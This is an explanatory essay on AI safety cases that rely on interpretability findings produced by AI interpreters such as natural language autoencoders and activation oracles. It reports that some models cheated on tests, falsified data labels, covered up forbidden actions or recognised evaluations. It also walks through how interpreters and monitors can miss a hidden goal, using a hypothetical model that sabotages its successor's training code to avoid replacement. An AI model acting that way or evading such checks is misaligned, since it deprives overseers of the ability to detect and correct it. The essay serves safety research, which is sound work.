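# Safety cases that rely on interpretability findings produced by AI

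## What is a safety case, and what does an AI interpreter add to it?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. Companies in nuclear power, aviation and other hazardous industries write them before major decisions, such as whether to build a plant or put a vehicle into service, and developers of advanced AI models have begun to write them too. For an AI model, some of the evidence can come from interpretability, the study of how a model computes its output from its input. That computation is arithmetic on a very large scale, and developers increasingly rely on other AI systems to interpret it. A safety case that cites their findings depends partly on what one AI system reported about another.

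### The parts of a safety case

Companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport used to assure safety by following design rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that these rules gave a company little reason to examine the safety of its system as a whole, according to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024). Safety cases put the burden of proof on the developer, whose system is considered unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is safe. A safety case needs an objective that defines how safe is safe enough, arguments that the system meets it, evidence for those arguments, and a scope within which the case applies. In the paper's sketch of a safety case for an AI model, the objective is a probability below one in ten million per year that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths.

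Safety cases are widely used, but there is little empirical evidence on whether they work. Practitioners mostly consider them effective, while some critics argue that they give a false sense of assurance.

Suppose a manufacturer wants to run a new train at 160 km/h on a line whose signals leave 1,200 metres for stopping. The *claim* is that the train stops within 1,200 metres from that speed. The *evidence* is a record of fifty test stops, the longest of them 1,050 metres. The *warrant* is the reason the evidence supports the claim, which here is that the test stops resembled those the train will make in service. Engineers often leave the warrant unstated because it seems obvious. *Ethical Assurance* (2021), which takes the term from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, shows why the warrant matters with an everyday example. You hear a knock and conclude that your friend is very likely at the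 door. That conclusion is sensible if you expect your friend at that hour, but the same knock supports it poorly if you don't.

A *defeater* is a specific reason to doubt part of the argument. Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, sorts defeaters by whether they attack the claim, the evidence, or the inference from the evidence to the claim. If one of the new trains has already overrun a signal, that is a reason to think the claim false. If the speedometer read too high during the tests, so that the train was really braking from 140 km/h, the evidence is bad. If all fifty stops took place on dry rails, the record may be accurate and the claim may be true, but the record doesn't establish the claim, because the train will also run in November with wet leaves on the line. On Goodenough's account, confidence in a claim grows as its defenders eliminate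 such doubts. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (2024) recommends keeping the doubts and their answers in the document, so that later assessors can see which ones somebody has already considered.

A developer can write a safety case for a weak AI model without looking inside it. The simplest argument is one of inability, that the model fails tests of dangerous skills and so could not do serious harm even if it tried. Once a model shows those skills, the developer has to argue that its safeguards hold, or that the model will not use its abilities to cause a catastrophe. The main reason for wanting evidence from inside the model is that behavioural tests give only limited support to a claim about what it will not do, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in ordinary use.

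### Why nobody can simply look

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers for each token, usually thousands long, called an *activation*. Developers can record every activation exactly, but *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the raw numbers as opaque to a human reader, even though they are rich in information about the model's computations.

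According to the superposition hypothesis, activations are opaque because a model represents more concepts than its activations have numbers, so the concepts overlap and each number takes part in many of them. No single number stands for "the user is a doctor". Researchers can partly undo the overlap with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. These directions, known as *features*, often correspond to something recognisable. But Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that nothing in the training requires this, and that somebody still has to work out afterwards what each feature means.

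Careful human work can turn a model's internal numbers into a tested explanation. Šekrst and Geld use as their standard an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues on Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model from Anthropic. When the researchers asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a feature associated with Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When they suppressed that feature and put one for California in its place, the model answered "Sacramento". An intervention like this can refute the explanation, because the output would not have changed as predicted if the feature had been doing something else. But the experiment took a great deal of human effort for one prompt, and a production model has millions of features and answers billions of requests a day. Automated interpretation is an attempt to get explanations without that labour.

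### Three forms of automated interpretability

The oldest form is labelling. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's GPT-4 to write a short explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons (single units of the network) in the older model GPT-2. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI*, GPT-4 writes each explanation from passages of text and the neuron's activity on them. It then uses the explanation to simulate the neuron's activity, and the explanation is scored by how closely the simulated activity matches the real activity. Researchers later applied the same idea to the features of sparse autoencoders.

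The test can detect bad labels because they predict badly. But as OpenAI acknowledged when announcing the work, a label describes which texts go with activity in the neuron, not what that activity does next. Activity on full stops might help the model produce a capital letter or count sentences, and the neuron would get the same label either way. Most of the explanations scored poorly, and *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found that even the highest-confidence explanations had high error rates.

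An interpretability agent chooses which measurements to take, whereas in labelling people choose which measurements the language model sees. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues built one such agent on Claude Opus 4.1 for *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026). It receives one component of a network and some prompts for a task, such as completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". In each round it analyses the last results, writes down three to five hypotheses and requests new experiments. These can show which words an intermediate state already favours, which earlier tokens the component draws on, or how the output changes when the component's activation comes from a different prompt. The agent can also write its own prompts, for instance to test whether the component responds to a name or only to the name's position. When it requests no more experiments,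 it submits a final description. On average, it took 4.5 rounds and 14 tool calls per component. The evidence available for a safety argument therefore depends on which experiments the agent chose to run, and the record does not show the ones it never thought of.

The newest form trains a language model to take activations as input and put them into words. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built models that answer questions about an activation. They start from a copy of the target model (the model under examination), give it a prompt that contains placeholder tokens and a question, and add the recorded activation v to the copy's own activation h at each placeholder:

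h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The factor ‖h‖, the length of h, rescales the inserted vector so that it is neither too large nor too small relative to the copy's own state. Training used about a million examples with known answers: questions about the instructions a model had received, yes-or-no questions about a text (such as whether a review is positive), and predictions of up to twenty tokens before or after the recorded passage. The resulting oracle could sometimes name a secret word that a target model had learned to hint at but never say.

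Activation oracles have two weaknesses that matter to anyone citing them. They were not trained to express uncertainty, so they often answer with little evidence. They may also reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that text alone, a confound that *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) identifies as a reason oracles are hard to evaluate. A developer learns nothing from such an answer that the transcript did not already show.

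### How a natural language autoencoder works

An oracle needs training questions with known answers, and for the most interesting facts about a model nobody has the answers. The natural language autoencoder, or NLA, which Anthropic published in May 2026, avoids the need for them. It turns an activation into text, turns the text back into an activation, and compares the result with the original. One round goes as follows:

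1. The target model processes a piece of text. Researchers record the activation h at one token and one layer, typically about two-thirds of the way through the network, and scale it to length 1.
2. The *verbalizer*, a copy of the target model, receives a fixed prompt with an empty slot. The vector h goes into the slot where the representation of a word would normally stand. The verbalizer then writes a description z, four or five short snippets of ordinary English.
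3. The *reconstructor*, another copy cut off after the layer from which h came, receives z and nothing else. A learned linear transformation of its final state yields an estimate ĥ of the original activation.
4. The error is the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖². Training adjusts both copies to shrink its average over many activations.

The two copies need different training methods. Training the reconstructor is ordinary regression, with a text as input and a known vector as the target. The verbalizer has no correct text to imitate, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train it with reinforcement learning. It writes several candidate descriptions of the same activation, each description receives the reward −‖h − ĥ‖², and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of description more likely.

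Training does not work if the verbalizer and reconstructor start as plain copies of the model, because the verbalizer has never been given an activation in place of a word and produces nonsense. The researchers therefore begin with a warm start, for which Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and wrote down what a language model would be "thinking about" at the point where each snippet breaks off. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. During the later reinforcement learning, a penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to the style it learned in the warm start. Only the warm start and this penalty make the English readable. According to the paper, the objective itself does not require z to be legible or related in meaning to what h contains.

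The standard measure of success is the fraction of variance explained, 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖², where E is the average over many activations and h̄ is the mean activation. A system that always returned the mean would score 0, and perfect recovery would score 1. The warm start typically reaches 0.3 to 0.4. After full training, the NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

### What a good reconstruction does not prove

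A score of 0.7 means that the remaining error is 30% of the error from always guessing the mean. It does not mean that 70% of the sentences are true, because the measure compares two lists of numbers and does not check the sentences against facts.

Šekrst and Geld give an example of how a description can identify a model's internal state without explaining it. Suppose a description says that an activation responds to apologetic vocabulary ("sorry", "unfortunately") and that it marks the model's decision to break bad news gently. The first statement may be all that the reconstructor needs to find the right region, so the second can be true, false or missing without much effect on the score. Replacing the second with a statement that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new wording happened to move the vector. This matters because a safety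 case would cite the description as an explanation.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) shows that part of the problem is mathematical and would remain with a perfect reconstructor. If the activation h and its reconstruction ĥ both have length 1, the lowest expected error that any reconstructor can reach from a text z is 2 − 2‖μ(z)‖, where μ(z) is the average of all the activations that could have led to that text. Suppose four equally likely activations point north, south, east and west. A text that correctly says "east or west" rules out half of them but doesn't reduce the error, because east and west average to zero and the lowest expected error is still 2, the same as with no text.

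Experiments show that false statements in a description can have almost no effect on its reconstruction score. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) took descriptions from a released NLA for the open model Qwen2.5-7B and changed specific claims, one at a time, to false alternatives. The reconstruction detectably depended on only about 2% of the 1,517 claims. Dingeto treats this as a lower bound because the test is not very sensitive. However, a further check also suggests that the reconstruction depends mostly on the gist of the description rather than its details, since the score survived paraphrase but collapsed when the content words were masked.

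Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, sabotaged the warm start of a natural language autoencoder (NLA). They instructed Claude to write summaries in which every statement was false, then trained one NLA from those and another from normal summaries. The sabotaged NLA explained 0.68 of the variance, against 0.70 for the normal one, even though 99.3% of the sabotaged NLA's claims were implausible. One likely reason is that Claude kept quoting the last token correctly even when told to invent everything else, and the snippet about the last token contributes most to reconstruction. The experiment used a small, dated model with little training data, and the normal NLA did badly too. Anthropic's NLA for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6 makes true claims far more often but has a lower reconstruction score (0.61), which is also a reason not to treat the score as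 a measure of truth.

Training evidently puts only weak pressure on the descriptions to be true. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from descriptions, losing a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than losing a false one, which is some evidence that the pressure exists. Strong pressure should make false claims rarer as training goes on, but they found that the rate stayed roughly flat. Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models and found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the reconstructor a weak check on individual claims, and they advise reading the descriptions for recurring themes and confirming anything important by other methods.

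All these tests concern claims about the text that the target model was processing, because a judge can check those against the transcript. A safety case needs claims about the model's own reasoning or aims, which can't be checked this way. Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), acknowledges that these claims could contain the same errors and are harder to verify.

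### Where the machine enters the argument

A safety case of this kind involves four roles. The *target model* is the model whose safety is in question. The *interpreter* is the AI system that examines the target's internals and reports what it finds. It may be a labeller, an agent, an oracle, an NLA, or a chain of several of these. The *developer* built the target, usually chose or built the interpreter, and writes the safety case. The *reviewer* judges whether the case supports the decision, and may work for the developer, an outside auditor or a regulator.

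Suppose the developer claims that the target model has no hidden goal. The evidence is a set of recorded activations, but the safety case reports only that the interpreter examined them and found no sign of a hidden goal. In the train example, a reviewer could open the test record, read "1,050 metres" and compare it with 1,200. Here the record consists of lists of numbers that neither the reviewer nor the developer can understand. The inference from those numbers to "no sign of a hidden goal" happens inside the interpreter.

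An interpretability finding often passes through several models. To find out whether Claude Opus 4.6 recognised that it was being tested, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an NLA describe the activations at 50 randomly chosen tokens of each transcript, and a second model graded the descriptions for signs of this recognition. Two of the researchers checked 186 of the grades by hand and agreed with 97% of them. This is good evidence that the grader reads the descriptions as people do, but it isn't evidence about whether the descriptions were true of the activations. An NLA also writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so covering all of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens is impractical and researchers have to sample.

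The warrant in such a case is that the interpreter would have reported a hidden goal if there had been one. This can be false even if nobody has made a visible mistake. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs in an auditing game, in which researchers plant a hidden motive in a model and an auditor tries to find it. The model was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit known flaws in reward models, the systems that grade a model's answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. An NLA trained at a layer just before the middle of the network produced descriptions that mentioned reward-model bias. NLAs trained two-thirds of the way through did not, although they often mentioned individual habits that the motive had produced. A developer who had trained only the later NLA could have truthfully stated that its descriptions did not mention such a motive, even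 though the motive was there. The safety case could therefore contain the same sentence whether a good interpreter had examined a safe model or an interpreter had looked in the wrong place in an unsafe one.

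## Where has interpretability already been cited to argue that a model is safe?

In early 2026 Anthropic published an argument that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of sabotage, citing interpretability as one of several kinds of evidence. Earlier arguments of this kind were mostly sketches, many written in 2024.

### Proposals from 2024

In *Safety cases at AISI* (2024), the British government's AI Safety Institute (AISI), since renamed the AI Security Institute, acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of the day. It called for detailed sketches instead, even if writing them meant guessing at the results of future research. It also distinguished between using interpretability only to detect misalignment (a mismatch between the model's aims and those its developers intended) and using it to remove the misalignment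 as well. A developer who only detects misalignment needs some evidence that the detector is accurate, for instance from a red team, a group that tries to defeat it. More generally, AISI said that a search that finds nothing counts as evidence only if there is a positive argument that the search was reliable.

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sorted the arguments open to a developer into four kinds:

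- inability: the model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting
- control: the safeguards around the model would stop it
- trustworthiness: the model could cause a catastrophe but reliably behaves as intended
- deference: credible AI advisers judge the model to be safe

They expected developers to move down this list as models grew stronger. They gave interpretability as an example of a possible building block under both control and trustworthiness, but they rated monitoring and arguments based on a model's written reasoning higher overall.

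Deference comes last in this scheme and is meant for a future in which AI systems have become too complex for people to assess. Relying on an AI interpreter introduces some deference much earlier. According to Clymer and colleagues, a deference argument needs AI advisers whose judgments are at least as reliable as those of human decision-makers, and which can be trusted to keep providing them. If a developer reports that an AI interpreter found no hidden goal, both conditions must hold for that step, even if people made every other judgment.

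A group led by Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, took up the threat of *scheming*, in which a model covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, split the risk into three factors:

P(scheming causes an unacceptable outcome) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme | can scheme) × P(unacceptable outcome | will scheme)

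The vertical bar means "given that". Interpretability bears mainly on the middle factor. For example, researchers might learn to tell from a model's internals whether it is trying to distinguish a staged temptation from a real opportunity. But Balesni and colleagues thought the science behind the middle factor was too immature for a core argument. Their three core arguments concern the other two factors: the model cannot scheme, it could not do serious harm by scheming, or safeguards would prevent the harm. They treated interpretability as supporting evidence at most, and put their proposal for probes that detect scheming directly from activations in an appendix, labelled speculative.

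### The rule for features of high concern

The closest thing to a safety argument based on interpretability alone is a sketch from Anthropic. In *Three sketches of ASL-4 safety case components*, Grosse (2024) considered what Anthropic might have to show before deploying a model at AI Safety Level 4, a tier in its safety policy for models more dangerous than those it had at the time. One sketch relied on interpretability, another on control, and the third on an analysis of what training had given the model an incentive to do. Grosse did not present the sketches as an official plan and wrote that none of them "fully succeeds" in dealing with the risk of sabotage.

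In the interpretability sketch, researchers would first learn a large dictionary of features of the kind that sparse autoencoders find. They would then pick out the *features of high concern*, such as one for the intent to carry out a harmful plan, partly by automated labelling and partly by observing which features become active when somebody instructs or perturbs the model to behave badly. If these features activated more than a handful of times in internal or external deployment, Anthropic would withdraw the model and go back to a weaker one. A language model would do some of the interpretation by writing the labels, but the decision rule depends only on the number of activations.

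Goldowsky-Dill, a researcher at Apollo Research, asked how anyone would find such features. The rule only makes sense if a feature of high concern almost never activates in ordinary use, because otherwise Anthropic would keep withdrawing safe models. But dictionary learning generally finds only features that occur on the inputs it was given, and automated labelling needs examples of a feature being active, so rare features provide little data for either. This is a problem for the safety argument, because months without an alarm might mean that the model never intended harm or that the dictionary never contained the feature.

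Goldowsky-Dill described several ways around this problem. Researchers could learn the features from the model before its safety training, or from transcripts of harmful behaviour that the model did not write. They could also tell the model to misbehave, although a model fit to deploy should refuse to do anything catastrophic even when told to. Features of medium concern are easier to learn because they also appear in harmless settings. For example, a model may acceptably lie while playing a shady car salesman, and a deception feature learned there might also activate when the model vouches for code in which it has hidden a back door. All of these methods depend on a feature learned in one setting still working in another. Goldowsky-Dill thought researchers could probably gather enough evidence to call this likely, but would struggle to become highly confident.

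A reply in support of the sketch acknowledged that finding these features was an open problem and might be impossible. It suggested sounding the alarm only when "intent to carry out a harmful plan" is active and a feature attributing the thought to a fictional character is not. This would reduce false alarms from storytelling, but it would not help with features that nobody has found.

### Four claims about Claude Opus 4.6

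Anthropic's first attempt at a real case of this kind was a pilot report on sabotage risk, which it released in October 2025 with two critical reviews. In the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Bowman said that the team had already drafted detailed cases for hypothetical future models, but that its focus changed "quite dramatically" when it had to work out what interpretability evidence it actually had or could expect soon.

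The report on Claude Opus 4.6 followed in early 2026. It defines sabotage risk as the risk that a model acts on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, and it considers eight ways this could happen, such as planting back doors in code or poisoning the training data of future models. The report makes four general claims that count against all eight. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, rated each claim after reading the unredacted text and asking Anthropic more than two dozen questions. The ratings below come from METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). "Dangerous goals" is short for Anthropic's term "dangerous coherent misaligned goals".

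| Anthropic's claim | Rigour of the argument | METR's position |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A model trained under Anthropic's current practices is relatively unlikely to have dangerous goals. | Sufficient | Agrees |
| 2. The alignment assessment found no evidence of dangerous goals in Opus 4.6. | Sufficient | Agrees |
| 3. Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be capable of hiding misaligned goals from such an assessment. | Significant issues | Uncertain |
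| 4. Limits on the model's unwritten reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult under the existing safeguards. | Significant issues | Agrees |

The alignment assessment in the second claim drew on simulated scenarios, interpretability investigations, monitoring of early use and external testing. METR's agreement with that claim means less than it may seem, because the claim is only that Anthropic looked and found nothing. Whether that result is evidence about the model depends on the third claim.

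How much an empty result should reassure a reviewer depends on how often the assessment would catch a model with a dangerous goal. Suppose the reviewer starts with a 10% chance that the model has such a goal, and the assessment never raises a false alarm. If it would catch nine such models out of ten, an empty result lowers the chance to about 1%. If it would catch only two out of ten, because most of these models can hide from it, the chance is still about 8%, even though the second claim is equally true in both cases.

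METR had two main reasons for doubt. First, it expected that Opus 4.6 could tell that the test scenarios were artificial, which is known as evaluation awareness. Good behaviour in those scenarios was then not very informative unless somebody also investigated how often the model recognised a test and what that changed. Second, Opus 4.6 had misbehaved in smaller ways, some of which the assessment had missed, and an assessment that misses small faults may miss larger ones of the same sort. METR counted 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on METR's tests of its abilities, compared with five for its predecessor, although METR had not checked the two models in the same way.

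This doubt also affected three of the eight routes to sabotage. METR judged that Anthropic had relied on the alignment assessment for those routes, and that the assessment was not sensitive enough to give strong assurance. METR still agreed with the overall conclusion that the risk was very low but not negligible. It added that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence from the model's behaviour rather than from its activations.

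Interpretability was therefore one of several kinds of evidence in this report. It was part of the assessment behind the second claim, and Anthropic also listed "exploratory interpretability investigations" in support of the third, after evidence about evaluation awareness, sabotage tests, the faithfulness of the model's written reasoning, and exercises with deliberately misaligned models. METR did not object to the interpretability work in particular, but found that the evidence for the third claim, taken together, did not strongly support it. It is also hard to tell from the exchange how much of the interpretability work an AI did, since METR discussed AI graders and AI scans only in other parts of the assessment.

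METR recommended that Anthropic set aside some assessment methods and never use them to improve a model. If a developer sees a worrying sign in a model's activations and retrains the model until the sign disappears, the developer might then cite its absence as evidence of safety, even though the retraining may have removed only the sign and not the misalignment itself.

### From supporting evidence to alarms

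Anthropic repeated the same claims in its February *Risk Report* (2026), but later reports arrange the argument differently. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, has separate sections on the model's capacity for opaque reasoning and for keeping secrets. Both sections are directly relevant to the question METR left open.

The August *Risk Report* (2026) mainly covered Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model. Its first claim was now that the models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The claim closest to the earlier search for hidden goals was that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely". Anthropic based this on experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to go wrong, an examination of how these models had been trained, and the alignment assessment. It claimed only "unlikely"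 or "somewhat unlikely" from each one alone, so "very unlikely" has to come from combining them. That works if the four could not easily all be wrong for the same reason. There is some reason to doubt this, because much of what Anthropic knows about its earlier models presumably came from similar alignment assessments. Anthropic also listed as a limitation that evaluation awareness might be more common than it believed.

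Interpretability's most useful numbers so far are on evaluation awareness. Anthropic's researchers used the natural language autoencoders described earlier to look for cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 seemed to recognise a test without saying so. The rate was 16% on a test of whether the model would take destructive actions while coding, 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of software problems, and under 1% in real use. AI systems did nearly all of the interpretation.

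The low rate in real use suggests that the autoencoder doesn't mention tests regardless of what it is shown. But test problems are written differently from real requests, and the autoencoder could produce the same gap by responding to that difference in style, even if Opus 4.6 had drawn no conclusion about being tested. The numbers are therefore good evidence that something in the activations differs between tests and real use, but weaker evidence that Opus 4.6 was thinking "this is a test" in 26% of cases.

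These findings weaken the developer's other evidence in a safety case. The developer argues that the model behaved well in testing and will therefore behave well in use, and a sign that the model recognised the tests is a defeater for that step. An alarm of this kind from an interpreter is much easier to handle than an empty result, because people can read the transcripts it points to and test the suspicion by making the scenario more realistic and running it again.

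Evaluation awareness has also weakened tests that don't involve interpretability. In September 2026 Apollo Research reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra mentioned in 41–51% of samples that it might be under evaluation, and Apollo had been given only three days for its testing. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. A model that detected signs of testing without mentioning them would look better on such a test, and only an examination of its internals could reveal that the result was misleading.

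According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the system card (technical document) that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos 5.2 reports that the model is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Reading what a model writes therefore covers less of its thinking than it used to, though these findings don't show that either model is hiding anything.

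### Where things stood in late 2026

OpenAI said on 28 September 2026 that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, how the company runs its training, and investigations after something goes wrong.

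Bu (2026), in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's safety guidelines for training. The documentation covers alignment training, containment and real-time monitoring. A colleague from outside the group that wrote the safety case looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, which the team must answer. Senior leaders then review the case, and each of them can veto the training run. If nobody responds in time to a high-priority alert from the monitors, training stops automatically. AI agents already do some of the checking by looking for faulty training environments and repairing them. None of the measures Bu describes involves inspecting the model's activations, so interpretability is not named as support for the case, though it could clearly help with the investigations. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* extended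 the approach from training to deployment, adding one review before staff can use a research model and another before release.

Apollo Research went further in specifying what a case must establish. In Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), published on 1 October, the central worry is subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the alignment or control of itself or its successors. Apollo holds that developers must be able to make four claims with confidence:

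1. Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers.
2. Strong evaluations and red teaming suggest that the model has no propensity to do so.
3. The model never attempted subversion while in use inside the company.
4. Subversive reasoning would be detected.

The fourth claim serves the same purpose as Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 could not hide its goals. Evaluations that found no subversion, and internal use in which nobody noticed any, are strong evidence only if subversion would have been visible. Apollo Research expects the model's legible reasoning to reveal subversion, and does not name interpretability in any of the four claims. Interpretability would become much more important to the fourth claim if models kept doing more of their reasoning without writing it down. A team of six from Apollo is now examining all four areas inside OpenAI, in a four-month pilot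 that *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced on 16 November.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) explains that Google DeepMind's team stopped trying to reverse-engineer models completely and turned to problems whose solutions would be directly useful. Anthropic's team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. It had found a full account of a model's mechanisms difficult to produce, but translating the model's internal activity into text was working well enough for Anthropic to build monitors on it and run them in production. The team also uses interpretability to investigate incidents, including some in which Claude models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey notes that these investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. The investigators know that something happened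 and roughly where in the transcript to look, whereas a developer trying to rule out a hidden goal doesn't know whether there is one or where to look for it.

In the monitors, AI systems read the activations first because there are too many for people to go through by hand. The team does not claim that the monitors are enough to keep a model safe, and Lindsey writes that the tools are not yet reliable enough to serve as a primary line of defence.

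## Which claims about the interpreter must hold for the argument to work?

Published safety cases combine interpretability with so many other kinds of evidence that it is hard to tell what an interpreter's report contributes on its own. An invented example makes this easier to see. Suppose a company wants version 3 of its model M to write code in the company's own repositories, including the code that will train version 4. Its safety case contains this argument:

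- Top claim: version 3 of M, used inside the company for coding, has no hidden goal that would lead it to sabotage the work.
- Evidence: an AI interpreter examined version 3 and gave a *clean result*, which means that it looked for such a goal and reported none.

A safety case is tied to a given context, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), so the top claim names a version, a setting and a task. The interpreter read activations from 5,000 coding sessions, described them in English, and ran further experiments wherever a description looked odd.

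Suppose the top claim is false. During training, M acquired the goal of preventing later models from replacing it. It acts on this goal only when it edits the training code for version 4, where it inserts small faults that look like ordinary mistakes. The interpreter could still have given a clean result, for instance because it examined the wrong copy of M or did not examine M while M was editing training code. The argument needs seven subclaims to rule out such possibilities. One could divide the argument more finely, but if any of the seven fails, M could have the hidden goal despite the clean result.

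In the table, a failure "destroys" the argument if the clean result then gives no reason to believe the top claim, and "weakens" it if some reason remains.

| Subclaim | What would show it false | What could support it | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Access*: the measurements come from the weights in use. | The company examined one set of weights and runs another. | Matching digital fingerprints of the two files; a rerun that reproduces the recorded activations | Destroys the argument, unless the two sets are known to behave almost identically |
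| *Coverage*: the inputs and components examined include those where the goal would show. | The goal shows in a kind of task or a layer that the interpreter skipped. | A comparison of the sampled sessions with M's planned work; tests of which layers reveal planted goals | Weakens it; destroys it if the gap includes the tasks where M would commit sabotage |
| *Detection*: the interpreter would probably have reported the goal. | The interpreter misses goals that researchers planted in similar models. | Blind tests on models with and without planted goals | Weakens it by degrees; destroys it if clean results are as common with a goal as without one |
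| *Faithfulness*: the interpreter's explanations describe what causes M's behaviour and not a mere correlate. | Changing the described state does not change the behaviour as predicted. | Interventions whose results someone predicted in advance | Usually weakens it |
| *Inference*: local findings support a statement about goals. | A model with a known hidden goal passes every local check. | A tested account of how goals appear in activations | Destroys the claim about goals; may leave a narrower claim standing |
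| *Integrity*: the interpreter is neither biased nor deceptive. | The interpreter reports a planted goal in other models but stays silent about the same goal in M or its relatives. | Tests that the interpreter cannot tell from real examinations; checks by unrelated methods | Bias weakens it; deception destroys it |
| *Currency*: the result still applies. | M, its tools or its work have changed in a way that matters. | A record of changes; a repeat examination | Destroys it for a substantially changed system; weakens it after a minor change |

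### Removing one subclaim at a time

To see what each subclaim does, suppose that it fails and the other six hold.

If *access* fails, the report may be accurate but describe a different model from the one deployed. The company might have examined the full version of M and then deployed a compressed copy, or sent the interpreter a copy saved before the last week of training. Access is the easiest subclaim to check, because comparing two files takes minutes and requires no theory of how M works.

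*Coverage* is harder. If the 5,000 sessions are all about websites and databases, the report can be entirely accurate and still give the company no information about the training code for version 4. Adding sessions with training code would help, but might not be enough. Balesni and colleagues list several reasons why a scheming model might behave well when someone offers it a chance to misbehave. The model might think the chance is real but too risky, or it might wait for a message from another AI system. It might also act on only one good opportunity in 10,000. In that case, even if all 5,000 sessions gave M a good opportunity, there would be about a 61% chance that M made no attempt in any of them.

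An interpreter could do better than a behavioural test here, because M might consider sabotage in many sessions but decide against it. But the interpreter has to read the layers and tokens where M considers it. In the auditing game described earlier, the planted motive showed up in descriptions from one layer but not from later ones. Clymer and colleagues raise the related problem that an interpretability method may be too coarse to detect the unintended reasoning.

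If *detection* fails, the interpreter looks in the right place but misses what is there. Clymer and colleagues describe a test for this in which evaluators train one model to misbehave on a narrow set of inputs and another to behave well on all inputs. The developers must then tell the two apart from their internals, using only inputs on which both behave the same. Passing many such tests is some reason to trust an interpreter, but Clymer and colleagues rate this evidence as only moderate in strength because it depends on an analogy. A goal that researchers planted may look different from one that M acquired by accident.

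*Faithfulness* matters for clean results as well as alarming ones, because a clean result is made up of thousands of harmless explanations, each taken as evidence that a state is not suspicious. For example, M might be choosing where to plant a fault while the interpreter describes M's state as "checking the training code for errors". The description fits the text on the screen, so the interpreter moves on to the next state.

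Balesni and colleagues' speculative design for a scheming detector might pick up a correlate of scheming instead of scheming itself. Researchers would record a model's activations on descriptions of people or AIs scheming, and again on descriptions of the same characters being honest. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, and the detector flags M whenever M's activations point far enough in that direction. Balesni and colleagues acknowledge that the detector might respond to thinking about deception rather than to engaging in it. It could then flag M for reading an article about fraud and miss sabotage by M.

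An intervention can help to distinguish a cause from a correlate. Clymer and colleagues suggest finding the variable that seems to represent a model's belief about whether it is safe to misbehave, and turning it up. If the model then behaves badly, it is probably only pretending to be aligned. If nothing happens, the result is less informative, because the researchers may have found the wrong variable. A correlate can still give useful warnings for as long as it keeps occurring together with the cause, so a failure of faithfulness usually weakens the argument without destroying it.

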